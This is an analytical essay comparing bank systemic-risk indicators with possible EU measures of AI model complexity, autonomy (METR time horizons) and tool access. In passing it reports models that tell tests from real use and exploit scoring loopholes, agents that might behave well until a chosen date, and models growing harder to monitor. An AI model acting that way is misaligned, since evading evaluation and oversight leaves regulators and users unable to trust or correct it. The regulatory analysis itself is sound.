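The Committee defends its method as relatively simple and more robust than the available models or a small set of indicators. This defence is partly convincing for the complexity indicators. All banks with total exposures above €200 billion have to publish the figures every year, and the amounts come from audited financial reporting systems that use common definitions. By comparison, two careful sources differ by a factor of forty on how many subsidiaries Goldman Sachs has.

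Banks could also manipulate company counts. A bank could dissolve hundreds of empty shells to lower its score without changing its important companies or their legal ties. Plan reviews are harder to game, but their results depend on the reviewer. The Bank of England publishes assessments of British banks using its own categories of weakness, and in 2022 it found shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. There is no common scale for comparing those findings with American ones.

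Still, the data are poor partly because regulators have not asked for better. Carmassi and Herring found it "astonishing", after the effort to designate G-SIBs, that doubt remained about how many subsidiaries each one had. They recommended that banks disclose their material entities, meaning companies above a set share of the group's assets or revenue and any others that provide critical services. An indicator based on these entities would be more useful than a count of every company, because banks could not lower it by dissolving shells and it could include the share of material entities whose owner is in another country. For Citigroup, the list would probably contain a few dozen companies instead of nearly two thousand. American regulators already require banks to name their material entities in their resolution plans, so the main task would be to agree on one threshold for all countries.

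## What an AI complexity indicator would have to measure

Counts of Goldman Sachs's subsidiaries differ by a factor of forty, even though the sources agree on what a company is and whose subsidiaries they are counting. Regulators have not settled what counts as an AI model or whose models to count. They would also have to decide what an indicator should stand for, because opacity and resolvability mean different things for a model than for a bank.

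### Opacity and resolvability in a model

A bank is opaque mostly because insiders know things that outsiders do not. The bank knows the borrowers behind its private loans and could publish more about them. An AI model is opaque to the extent that outsiders cannot explain and predict its behaviour. Its developer has the parameters, the training data and the results of its own tests, but often cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer either. Better disclosure would therefore reduce opacity less than it does with a bank.

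Predicting a model's behaviour and explaining it are separate abilities. An operator who has watched a model sort a million invoices may predict its error rate well without knowing how it reads them. An engineer may work out why an agent deleted a folder even though they could not have foreseen it. Prediction probably matters more for designation, because a regulator wants to know whether tests before release describe the model's behaviour afterwards. It is also easier to check. If a developer's tests suggest one harmful action in 10,000 tasks and operators' logs show four, the forecast was off by a factor of four. A bank's valuation of a Level 3 asset gets a similar check when someone buys the asset or the borrower repays it. A model's rate of harmful actions has no single correct value, though, because new users and tools keep creating untested situations.

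For AI, resolvability is about whether someone can stop a deployed system, roll it back or replace it, and how badly this would affect the people who rely on it. Stopping it usually means cutting off its access to servers and accounts. Rolling it back means reinstating an earlier version of the model and undoing what the agent has already done. The first may take minutes, while the second may be impossible if the agent has sent payments or deleted records. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also counts difficulty of reversal among the features that make a risk systemic.

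The cost of replacement depends heavily on the user. Suppose an insurer has an agent that settles 4,000 claims a day, and its remaining staff can settle 1,000. If the provider withdraws the model, claims pile up:

**backlog = (claims arriving per day − claims staff can settle per day) × days until a replacement works**

If the insurer needs 30 working days to test a replacement, the backlog reaches 90,000 claims. The new agent and the staff together can settle 5,000 claims a day while 4,000 arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 90 days. An insurer that kept a second model ready to take over within two days would have a backlog of 6,000 claims and clear it in six days. Both insurers lost the same model, and preparation made the difference, as it did in 2016 when Citigroup's resolution plan fared better than those of simpler banks.

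The bank score counts the cost to customers of losing a service under substitutability, and the work of winding the bank down under complexity. An AI measure of resolvability would need to include both, because a measure of shutdown difficulty alone would give a low score to a model that is easy to switch off but impossible to do without.

The bank score includes trading and available-for-sale securities because many banks hold the same assets and lose money together. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar danger in AI when hundreds of applications run on one model, or several institutions use models trained on similar data, and all of them fail at once. That risk depends on how many people use a model and what models have in common, so a measure of reach would suit it better than a measure of complexity.

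### Where the comparison breaks down

Accounting standards determine which companies belong to a bank's consolidated group, and an external auditor signs the accounts. One AI model can run in thousands of deployments, each with its own tools, permissions and consequences if withdrawn, and the developer may not know about all of them. Signatories of the Code must be ready to describe to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, how their model is integrated into AI systems. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, this duty applies only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information", a limit that a bank could not apply to information about its swaps.

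Even the word "model" has no settled meaning. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 documents from regulators, standards bodies and other organisations. They collected 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model, and found the boundary between the two ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction is workable, but it treats access to tools, and much of what people mean by autonomy, as properties of the system, whereas EU law lists both as criteria for designating models.

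The Code uses the word "model" in two ways to deal with a model's many versions. When a developer assesses risk, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those among them with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. When a developer compares models, it means a single version. A regulator would have to pick one meaning for a score. If it scored versions separately, a developer could split one product into several low-scoring ones. If it scored them together, a restricted version for schools would get the same score as the unrestricted version used by the developer's own engineers.

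Copying causes a harder problem. A resolution authority takes control of a bank through its legal entities, and every contract has a party that the authority can find. A model's weights (its parameters) are a file that can be copied. ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, comes in three sizes. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) reports that anyone can download the smallest, while the two larger ones run only through the developer's own interface, which filters requests for safety. The developer could switch off the larger models, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A scale for how hard a model is to withdraw would therefore need a top value for "impossible", and every model with public weights would receive it, even if the model were harmless.

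Stopping a service can also leave the original problem unsolved. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT from operating in Italy because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restriction applied to the service, while the data may have remained embedded in the model.

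### What European law already names

Under the AI Act, a model can be classed among "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training compute is above the threshold. The Commission can also decide, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The table lists the seven criteria, from Prighter's *Annex XIII*, beside the nearest categories of the bank score.

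| Criterion in Annex XIII | Nearest category in the bank score |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Size |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Size |
| (c) Computation used for training | Size |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | None |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Complexity, in part |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | Substitutability and interconnectedness |
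| (g) Number of registered end-users | Substitutability and interconnectedness |

Annex XIII addresses complexity only in criterion (e), under which the Commission is to take account of a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to" when it considers the model's evaluations. The Annex does not cover how well anyone can explain the model or how hard it would be to withdraw. It assigns no weights to its criteria, and its only numerical threshold is a presumption of high impact once a developer has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. Annex XIII designation rests entirely on this kind of judgement, which the Basel Committee reserves for exceptional cases.

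The Code has a longer list of 37 possible sources of systemic risk, and unlike the Annex, it separates a model's capabilities from how and where people use the model. The first group includes the abilities to operate autonomously and to use tools. The second includes the degree of human oversight and access to tools, computing power or physical systems. A highly capable agent confined to a test environment would rank high in the first group and low in the second. The second group also includes a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency, which is the item closest to opacity. But developers use this list to find risks in models that the law already covers, and it does not determine which models are covered.

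The Commission appears never to have used the Annex XIII route. By early December 2026, neither such a designation nor the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish under the European Commission's *Article 52* was public. A likely reason for the lack of designations is that the leading developers' models exceed the compute threshold, so they are presumed to have systemic risk without a Commission decision. The Commission did designate ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, but under the Digital Services Act. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) reported that ChatGPT qualified as a very large search engine because it had at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Its web search tool was part of the reason the Commission classed it as a search engine, but the number of users triggered the designation, which applies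 to a service rather than a model.

As the law stands, even a very good indicator in Annex XIII would miss any model considered too specialised, and the protein model ESM3 may be one. Its smallest version took about a tenth of the computation that triggers the presumption. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, though, and Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 could make several steps in building a biological weapon easier. The Commission could designate it on those grounds if it counted as a general-purpose model. But the Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a sign of generality, and ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could take a different view.

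The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about monitoring concerns opacity, which is not among the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could add opacity without a new act of parliament, because Article 52 lets it update the criteria through delegated acts (its own secondary legislation).

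The research behind the criteria has a similar gap. JRC (2025), a collection of studies from the Commission's in-house research centre, covers compute, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risk. One of the studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure reach. None of the collection's headings refers to explainability or the cost of withdrawal.

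### Six tests from the bank record

More than a decade of bank scoring has shown how indicators go wrong once money depends on them. Six properties would have prevented most of these problems, but each of the three bank indicators has only some of those properties.

| Test | Derivatives notional | Level 3 assets | Trading and available-for-sale securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined unit | Yes, the face amount in the contract | Partly, since the boundary of Level 3 is a matter of judgement | Mostly, through accounting and liquidity categories |
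| Checkable by someone other than the bank | Yes, the counterparty has the same figure | Weakly, because auditors review the bank's own estimates | Mostly, except for the bank's intentions |
| Comparable across banks | Mostly, apart from client clearing | Weakly, because banks set their own thresholds | Partly, because US and international categories differ |
| Costly to lower without lowering the risk | No, compression is cheap | Partly, since the assets are hard to sell but easier to reclassify | No, if the score uses one date or the bank can reclassify |
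| Informative beyond size | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Available when the decision is made | Yes, for a yearly list | Yes, though the values may be stale | Yes, for a yearly list |

A unit is well defined if two people who count the same thing separately get the same number. Notional amounts meet this test easily. A total of Level 3 assets can fail it, because two banks with different thresholds can put the same bond in different levels. A count of an AI agent's tools could fail in the same way, because one person might count a connection to an email account as one tool, while another might count it as three, for reading, sending and deleting messages.

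Notional amounts are easy to check because someone other than the bank holds a record of every contract. Most quantities in AI have no such second record, although operators' logs could provide one for what agents do. Uuk reports that three civil society organisations pointed out in an open letter that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, compute use and test results. The Code's call for reproducible evaluations is a start. A developer can meet this standard by, for example, giving the AI Office its test data and code.

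Scores are comparable only if developers put similar effort into measuring. The Code uses the term "model elicitation" for technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do, for instance by giving it better instructions or tools. If one developer spends a week on this and another spends two months, equally capable models will get different scores. Banks that use different Level 3 thresholds have the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The regulator has to set the amount of effort or do the measuring itself.

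An indicator is costly to lower when the cheapest cosmetic reduction costs more than the lower score saves. In the earlier example of a bank just above a threshold, selling securities in December and buying them back in January cost about €67 million and saved €250 million a year, so the securities indicator fails this test. If the score used the average of four quarter-ends, the bank would have to repeat the sale four times at a cost of about €267 million, which is more than it would save. More frequent measurement can thus repair a weak indicator, but it helps less with the notional amount of derivatives, because compression costs so little.

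An AI developer could likewise remove an agent's tools for the week of the assessment and restore them afterwards, though continuous records would make that harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model's measured autonomy could therefore come out too low without anyone at the developer intending it, whereas a bank's figure falls at year-end because somebody arranged it. Investigating the developer's motives would not uncover such an error.

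The bank indicators give supervisors information that size does not, but less than three independent measures would, because any one of them accounts for roughly half of the differences in another. They also failed to predict which resolution plans the American agencies would reject in 2016. An AI complexity indicator would similarly have to add information beyond training compute and general capability. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a general measure that statistically combines many benchmark scores into a few dimensions, chosen to account for most of the differences between models. If scores on an autonomy test merely rise and fall with that measure, the test would add as little to it as a count of a bank's industries adds to its total assets.

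A regulator could test whether a complexity indicator adds information beyond compute and general capability. The regulator would predict each model's complexity score from those two measures, then check whether the difference between the actual and predicted scores helps to predict outcomes such as incidents or the time customers need to replace the model. This requires records of many incidents and withdrawals, and the equivalent test for banks has never had data on more than a handful of large failures.

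Timing is the easiest test for banks to meet. A bank's surcharge is based on figures that are about two years old when it takes effect, which is tolerable because large banks change slowly and supervisors score them again every year. AI developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The compute figure is available by then, because developers can plan compute before training starts. But the model may not yet have any customers or tools, so nobody can measure what it will be able to reach or how much disruption its withdrawal would cause.

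According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Designation can therefore come too early as well as too late. Under Article 52, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Late designation matters more for complexity, because a model that looked simple at release may later run payments for thousands of companies. Article 52 sets no deadline for designating a model, so the Commission could still designate it then if someone were still measuring its complexity.

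## Measuring how autonomously an AI agent can act

Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider a model's "level of autonomy" but doesn't specify how to measure it. The phrase can mean how difficult a task the model could finish without help, or how much its users let it do before someone has to approve or correct its actions. The two can differ widely. A model able to rebuild a company's billing system may be used to draft emails that a clerk reads before sending, while a thermostat runs for years without supervision even though it can do very little.

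A regulator can test a model's capabilities before deployment, but no test of the model alone will reveal how much autonomy users grant it, because that varies from one deployment to the next.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent is likely to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes.

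METR starts with a collection of tasks, such as writing a function to a specification or training a program to classify images. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the version it reanalyses, mostly in software engineering. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is correct.

METR then times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. It usually collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task counts as two hours long, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

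Next, the AI agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time. Suppose a small test has five tasks at each of five lengths, so the agent makes 30 runs at each length:

| Human time | Successful runs out of 30 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
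| 8 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)**

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the example, *h* = 2 hours and β = 1 fit exactly, because the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Real results scatter around the curve. METR (2026) gives the formula for horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes for this agent.

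An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that would take a person two hours. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Many people misread it as how long the agent can run on its own, but the agent often finishes such work several times faster than a person would.

An agent that can finish long tasks is evidently not always good at controlling how long it works, so running time needs a separate test. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for a set duration, from about a minute to several days, on 222 tasks. OpenAI's Astra kept to the requested time and Anthropic's Fable did not, although both are among the strongest models available.

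### The latest figures and how far to trust them

In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The leading model of March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, so the leading horizon has doubled roughly five times in twenty months.

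Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are much more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested about the human timings. Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also found a mistake in its own curve-fitting program, which it corrected in March 2026.

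Estimates are least certain for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12 hours literally because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had estimated rather than measured how long many of them take humans.

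The interval is so wide because the tasks were almost too easy to measure the agent's limit. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take eight hours and an agent succeeds on two thirds of them (odds of 2 to 1). If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, its horizon is 16 hours. If they halve with every second doubling, it is 32 hours. The results at eight hours are the same in both cases, so the slope has to be estimated from shorter tasks, which the agent seldom fails. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

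The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because someone has to pay several professionals to spend days on each one. Longer tasks are also harder to mark, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research plan was worth pursuing.

For the November update, METR also gave models work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models are therefore improving on these tasks too, but staff judgements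 can't be converted into hours.

### What half the time means

An agent with a two-hour horizon might succeed half the time on every two-hour task, or always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the rest. An operator can learn which tasks the second agent can do without supervision, but can't predict whether the first will succeed on any given attempt. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, fell between these cases. It always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

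Repeated runs can show whether the agent is equally likely to solve every task of a given length or always solves some and never solves others. In the worked example, if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the agent, its four-run horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row, would be 23 minutes, less than a fifth of the ordinary two-hour horizon. If the agent always or never solved each task, the four-run horizon would still be two hours. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, on average across models. That would be about 50 minutes here. For an agent that works unattended, the four-run horizon is a better figure to report than the ordinary one, and the tester already has the runs needed to calculate it.

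Horizon estimates at higher success rates are more contentious. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because the method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer-use tasks. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that would take a person under 45 minutes and none that would take longer than about two and three quarter hours. It therefore has no 50% horizon in that range, while leading models' software horizons at the time were many hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

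*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters infer from models' general test scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, that would explain much of the gap. Differences between tasks probably explain some of the rest, since METR's are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most office work.

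One number cannot describe how autonomously an AI agent can act across all kinds of work. Bank regulators would find this problem familiar, because one number cannot describe all of a bank's business either. But a regulator would have to decide which kinds of work matter for designation before choosing the tasks to test. A model that can complete long software tasks on its own may be a serious concern for computer security even if it cannot book a flight.

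### Elicitation

A model acts only through the software around it, which METR calls a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results and prompts the model for its next step. Much of the work of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability, is choosing and adjusting the scaffold and setting a large enough computing budget.

Small gains in success rate produce large increases in the horizon. Suppose a better scaffold doubles the odds of success at every task length in the worked example. The success rate on two-hour tasks then rises from 50% to 67%, and the horizon doubles from two hours to four.

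A simple scaffold can be enough. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, did no better than METR's own scaffolds when tested with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of METR's scaffolds only lets the model act, see the result and act again. This is reassuring about METR's results, but competent people on both sides of the comparison were trying to get the best from the model, so the finding may not hold for a developer with a reason to want a low score.

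Other testing choices matter as much. An agent may fail a task only because its computing budget was too small, so METR checks whether each model had enough. An agent may also pass a task by exploiting a loophole in the scoring program. METR searches for such cases automatically, and several people review them and decide the scores. Counting loopholes as successes would lengthen the horizon, while counting every suspicious run as a failure would shorten it. A regulator would need written rules for both computing budgets and loopholes, as the Basel Committee did for client clearing.

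### The autonomy that users grant

Most schemes for describing granted autonomy use ordered levels. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scale from 0 to 4. The insurer's claims agent from the earlier example could sit at any point on it:

| Level | What the system does | The claims agent at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to direct prompts | Answers a clerk's question about a policy |
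| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation | Looks up a claim after the clerk agrees |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints | Assesses a claim and waits for approval to pay it |
| 3 | Works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions | Settles and pays claims all day |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment | Starts more agents when claims pile up |

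Toh and Jain would use the scale to decide who may have access to a system. A system at level 3 or 4 moves towards their most restricted tier, even if capability tests alone would place it lower. In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang defined five levels by the role left to the user, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their version is easier to apply to a product, because a designer can see from the screen what the user has to do.

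Any such scale is weakest at its boundaries. Toh and Jain do not say how long an "extended period" is, so one assessor could put an agent that works for 40 minutes at level 2 and another at level 3. Two banks can similarly put the same bond in different fair-value levels. The numbers also only rank the levels. Nothing suggests that moving from 1 to 2 adds as much danger as moving from 3 to 4, so an average of 2.5 across a model's deployments would mean very little.

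In 2025, Cihon and colleagues proposed scoring an agent's code without running the agent. An assessor reads the code to see what the agent's actions can affect and how much human oversight the code requires. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit. One AutoGen setting determines whether the agent asks a person for input at every turn, only at the end, or never, and another caps the number of automatic replies in a row. Reading settings is safe and takes little work, and two assessors should agree on what they are. But a user can change them in seconds, and model providers normally cannot see their customers' code.

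The remaining approach is to record what agents do in use, as Anthropic did for Claude Code in figures published in February 2026. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic's leading model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, but the gap between the two figures is smaller than it appears because the horizon is measured in human working time and the agent works faster.

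Anthropic also found that new users let the agent proceed without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. A regulator measuring oversight would have to choose between counting approvals, which would make experienced users' oversight look lower, and counting interruptions, which would make it look higher.

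The choice of statistic also matters. A hypothetical model has a million sessions a month. In 995,000 of them a person steps in after two minutes, and in the other 5,000 the agent works alone for ten hours. The median and the 99th percentile are both two minutes, while the 99.9th percentile is ten hours. The long sessions are 0.5% of the total but account for 60% of the unattended time. For designation, total hours spent in long unattended runs is probably the most useful of these figures, because it rises with both the length of the runs and the number of people who allow them.

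### A proposal to regulate by autonomous operation

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes regulating advanced agents mainly according to the extent of their autonomous operation. The paper addresses risks on the scale of human extinction and calls for prohibiting action sequences that are too long, which goes well beyond designation.

Osogami begins by arguing that thresholds on training compute miss much of an agent's ability to reason and plan, which now comes from computation the agent does while working. Counting that computation as well would not be enough, Osogami argues, because several operators can divide it among themselves and agents can store results for later use, so nobody can say where one run ends. Agents that keep learning also blur the line between training and use.

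An agent's actions are easier to observe than the state of the world, because its software records every command it sends, while nobody can observe everything those commands affect. Developers can check individual actions and remove the harmful ones, and a few actions in a row are not much more dangerous than one. No one can be as sure that thousands or millions of actions are safe when an agent has chosen them to serve a goal. Osogami's simplest rule therefore extends permission one step at a time. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions have very low risk, then sequences of *T* actions have low risk and regulators can allow them.

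The rule needs a great deal of evidence. If an agent completes *n* runs without a serious incident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its incident rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that serious harm occurs less than once in a million runs takes about three million clean runs, and the rule would require new evidence at each length. Even that evidence would do little to rule out the agents Osogami worries about most, which might behave well until a chosen date and then cause harm.

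Deciding what counts as one action is also difficult. An agent that sends 500 commands one after another has taken 500 actions, but if it writes the same commands into a script and runs the script, it has taken two. As with compression, the count falls, here by more than 99%, while the effect on the outside world stays the same. More capable models already need fewer steps, which METR gives as one reason why agents finish tasks faster than people. A limit on the number of actions could therefore restrict a less skilled agent before a more skilled one. Splitting the work between ten agents would also lower the count for each agent if the rule counted them separately.

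A user may also approve an agent's next steps without reading them. If each click on "continue" resets the count, these approvals make one long run register as many short ones. The length of a run is a poor guide to its consequences, which depend on what the agent can access. An agent may do no harm in ten thousand steps inside a sealed test environment but cause harm with a single payment.

It is also unclear whether an agent becomes less reliable the longer it works. In METR's data, the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer than it would if the failure rate were constant, and some analysts concluded that agents become steadier as a task goes on. Zhao proves that this cannot be inferred from the curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure for each hour of length, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The overall success rate is 70% for one-hour tasks,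 53% for two-hour tasks and 43% for three-hour tasks. The apparent hourly failure rate drops from 30% to 24% and then 19% because hard tasks account for fewer and fewer of the successes, although the rate never changes on any individual task.

Zhao used repeated runs to separate the two explanations. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. These findings concern failure to finish a task, and harmful actions may follow a different pattern.

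These objections are serious for a ban, which has to draw a line between safe and unsafe lengths of unattended operation. They are less serious for designation, because a regulator could treat long unattended operation as one sign that a model deserves closer supervision without having to prove that anything shorter is safe.

### The six tests applied to autonomy

The four measures have nearly opposite strengths.

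| Test | Time horizon | Autonomy level | Score from code | Hours of long unattended runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined unit | Yes, though experts estimate many of the longest human times | Weakly, because the boundaries need judgement | Mostly, for a given toolkit | Yes, once rules define a human intervention |
| Checkable by someone else | Yes, with access to the model and the tasks | Partly, from the product's design | Yes, with access to the code | Partly, because provider and operator may both have logs |
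| Comparable across models | Only with the same tasks and similar elicitation | Weakly | Weakly, because toolkits differ | Partly, because kinds of work differ |
| Costly to lower without lowering the risk | No, weak elicitation is cheap | No, a token approval step is enough | No, for the same reason | No, unless empty approvals do not count |
| Informative beyond compute and general capability | Probably little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
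| Available when the decision is made | Yes, if testers get early access | Only for known deployments | Only for known deployments | No, only after release |

Outside evaluators measure time horizons, but developers control much of what they can publish. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. A bank's auditor also keeps most of what it sees confidential, but a bank supervisor can demand the underlying records, and a regulator of AI models would need the same power.

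Until now, the worry has been that developers would game the measurement to inflate their horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks have public descriptions, so a developer could train its model on similar ones. Designation would instead give developers a reason to understate their horizons, and the easiest way to do so would be to put less work into elicitation. Developers do have one reason for honesty that banks lack, because a long horizon helps to sell a model, while banks don't advertise their Level 3 assets. A company that told customers its agent could handle a week's work would struggle to defend a two-hour figure to a regulator.

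The time horizon's main weakness is that it adds little to a measure of general capability. Forecasters infer the horizons in Naam's comparison from an index that combines many other tests, which makes sense only if the horizons and the index move closely together. The four-run horizon might add more, since two models with equal average success can differ in how consistently they succeed. Usage records would add the most, because two equally capable models can have very different users.

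METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, about as long as a developer has to notify the Commission under the AI Act. Keeping the figure current is harder because, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon grows tenfold each year. It would pass a fixed cut-off set at eight times today's level in about eleven months. A bank's figures are two years old when its surcharge takes effect, and a time horizon that old would be about a hundred times too short. Regulators could collect usage records every month, but only from operators and providers willing or obliged to share them.

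## Measuring an AI agent's access to tools and systems

The damage an unattended agent can do depends on its access to tools and systems, meaning the software, accounts, data and physical systems it can reach and change. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes this access from autonomy, which depends on how the agent is configured. An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. Stein argues that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and that its tools determine whether misbehaviour leads to harm.

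Access therefore affects how much damage a failure would do, which is also what the bank score measures. Two agents built on the same model may misread invoices equally often, but only the one that can pay invoices will lose money through those errors.

### How an agent gets access

The scaffold is the software through which a model acts. It gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. A payment tool, for example, might require an account number and an amount.

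Two agents with identical lists of tools can have very different access, because most tools that reach private systems also need a credential, such as a password or an access key. An email tool with the key to one mailbox can send messages from that mailbox, while the same tool with an administrator's key might send them from every mailbox in the company. The account behind the key may let its holder only read data, or also write and delete it, spend money up to a limit, or operate equipment such as a warehouse robot.

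The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is the most common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any agent that follows the protocol. A server can also offer "resources", which are read-only sources such as files and database records (*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing*, 2025). A count of tools could therefore miss a database that an agent can read, although many developers also provide read access through tools.

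Agents look up which tools a server offers when they connect to it. If the server's owner adds a tool, an agent may gain it without any decision by the company that deployed the agent, unless that company approves each tool separately. A server on an employee's own computer "runs with your user account permissions", according to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), so a server that lists only a tool for reading a calendar could still open any file the employee can open.

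### Two agents with ten tools each

Suppose a retailer has two agents. The research agent has ten tools that each search or read a public source, such as a news site or a company register. The operations agent also has ten. Four read invoices, bank balances, server logs and server status. The other six pay suppliers, refund customers, change suppliers' bank details, install software on the retailer's 400 servers, restart those servers and delete old backups.

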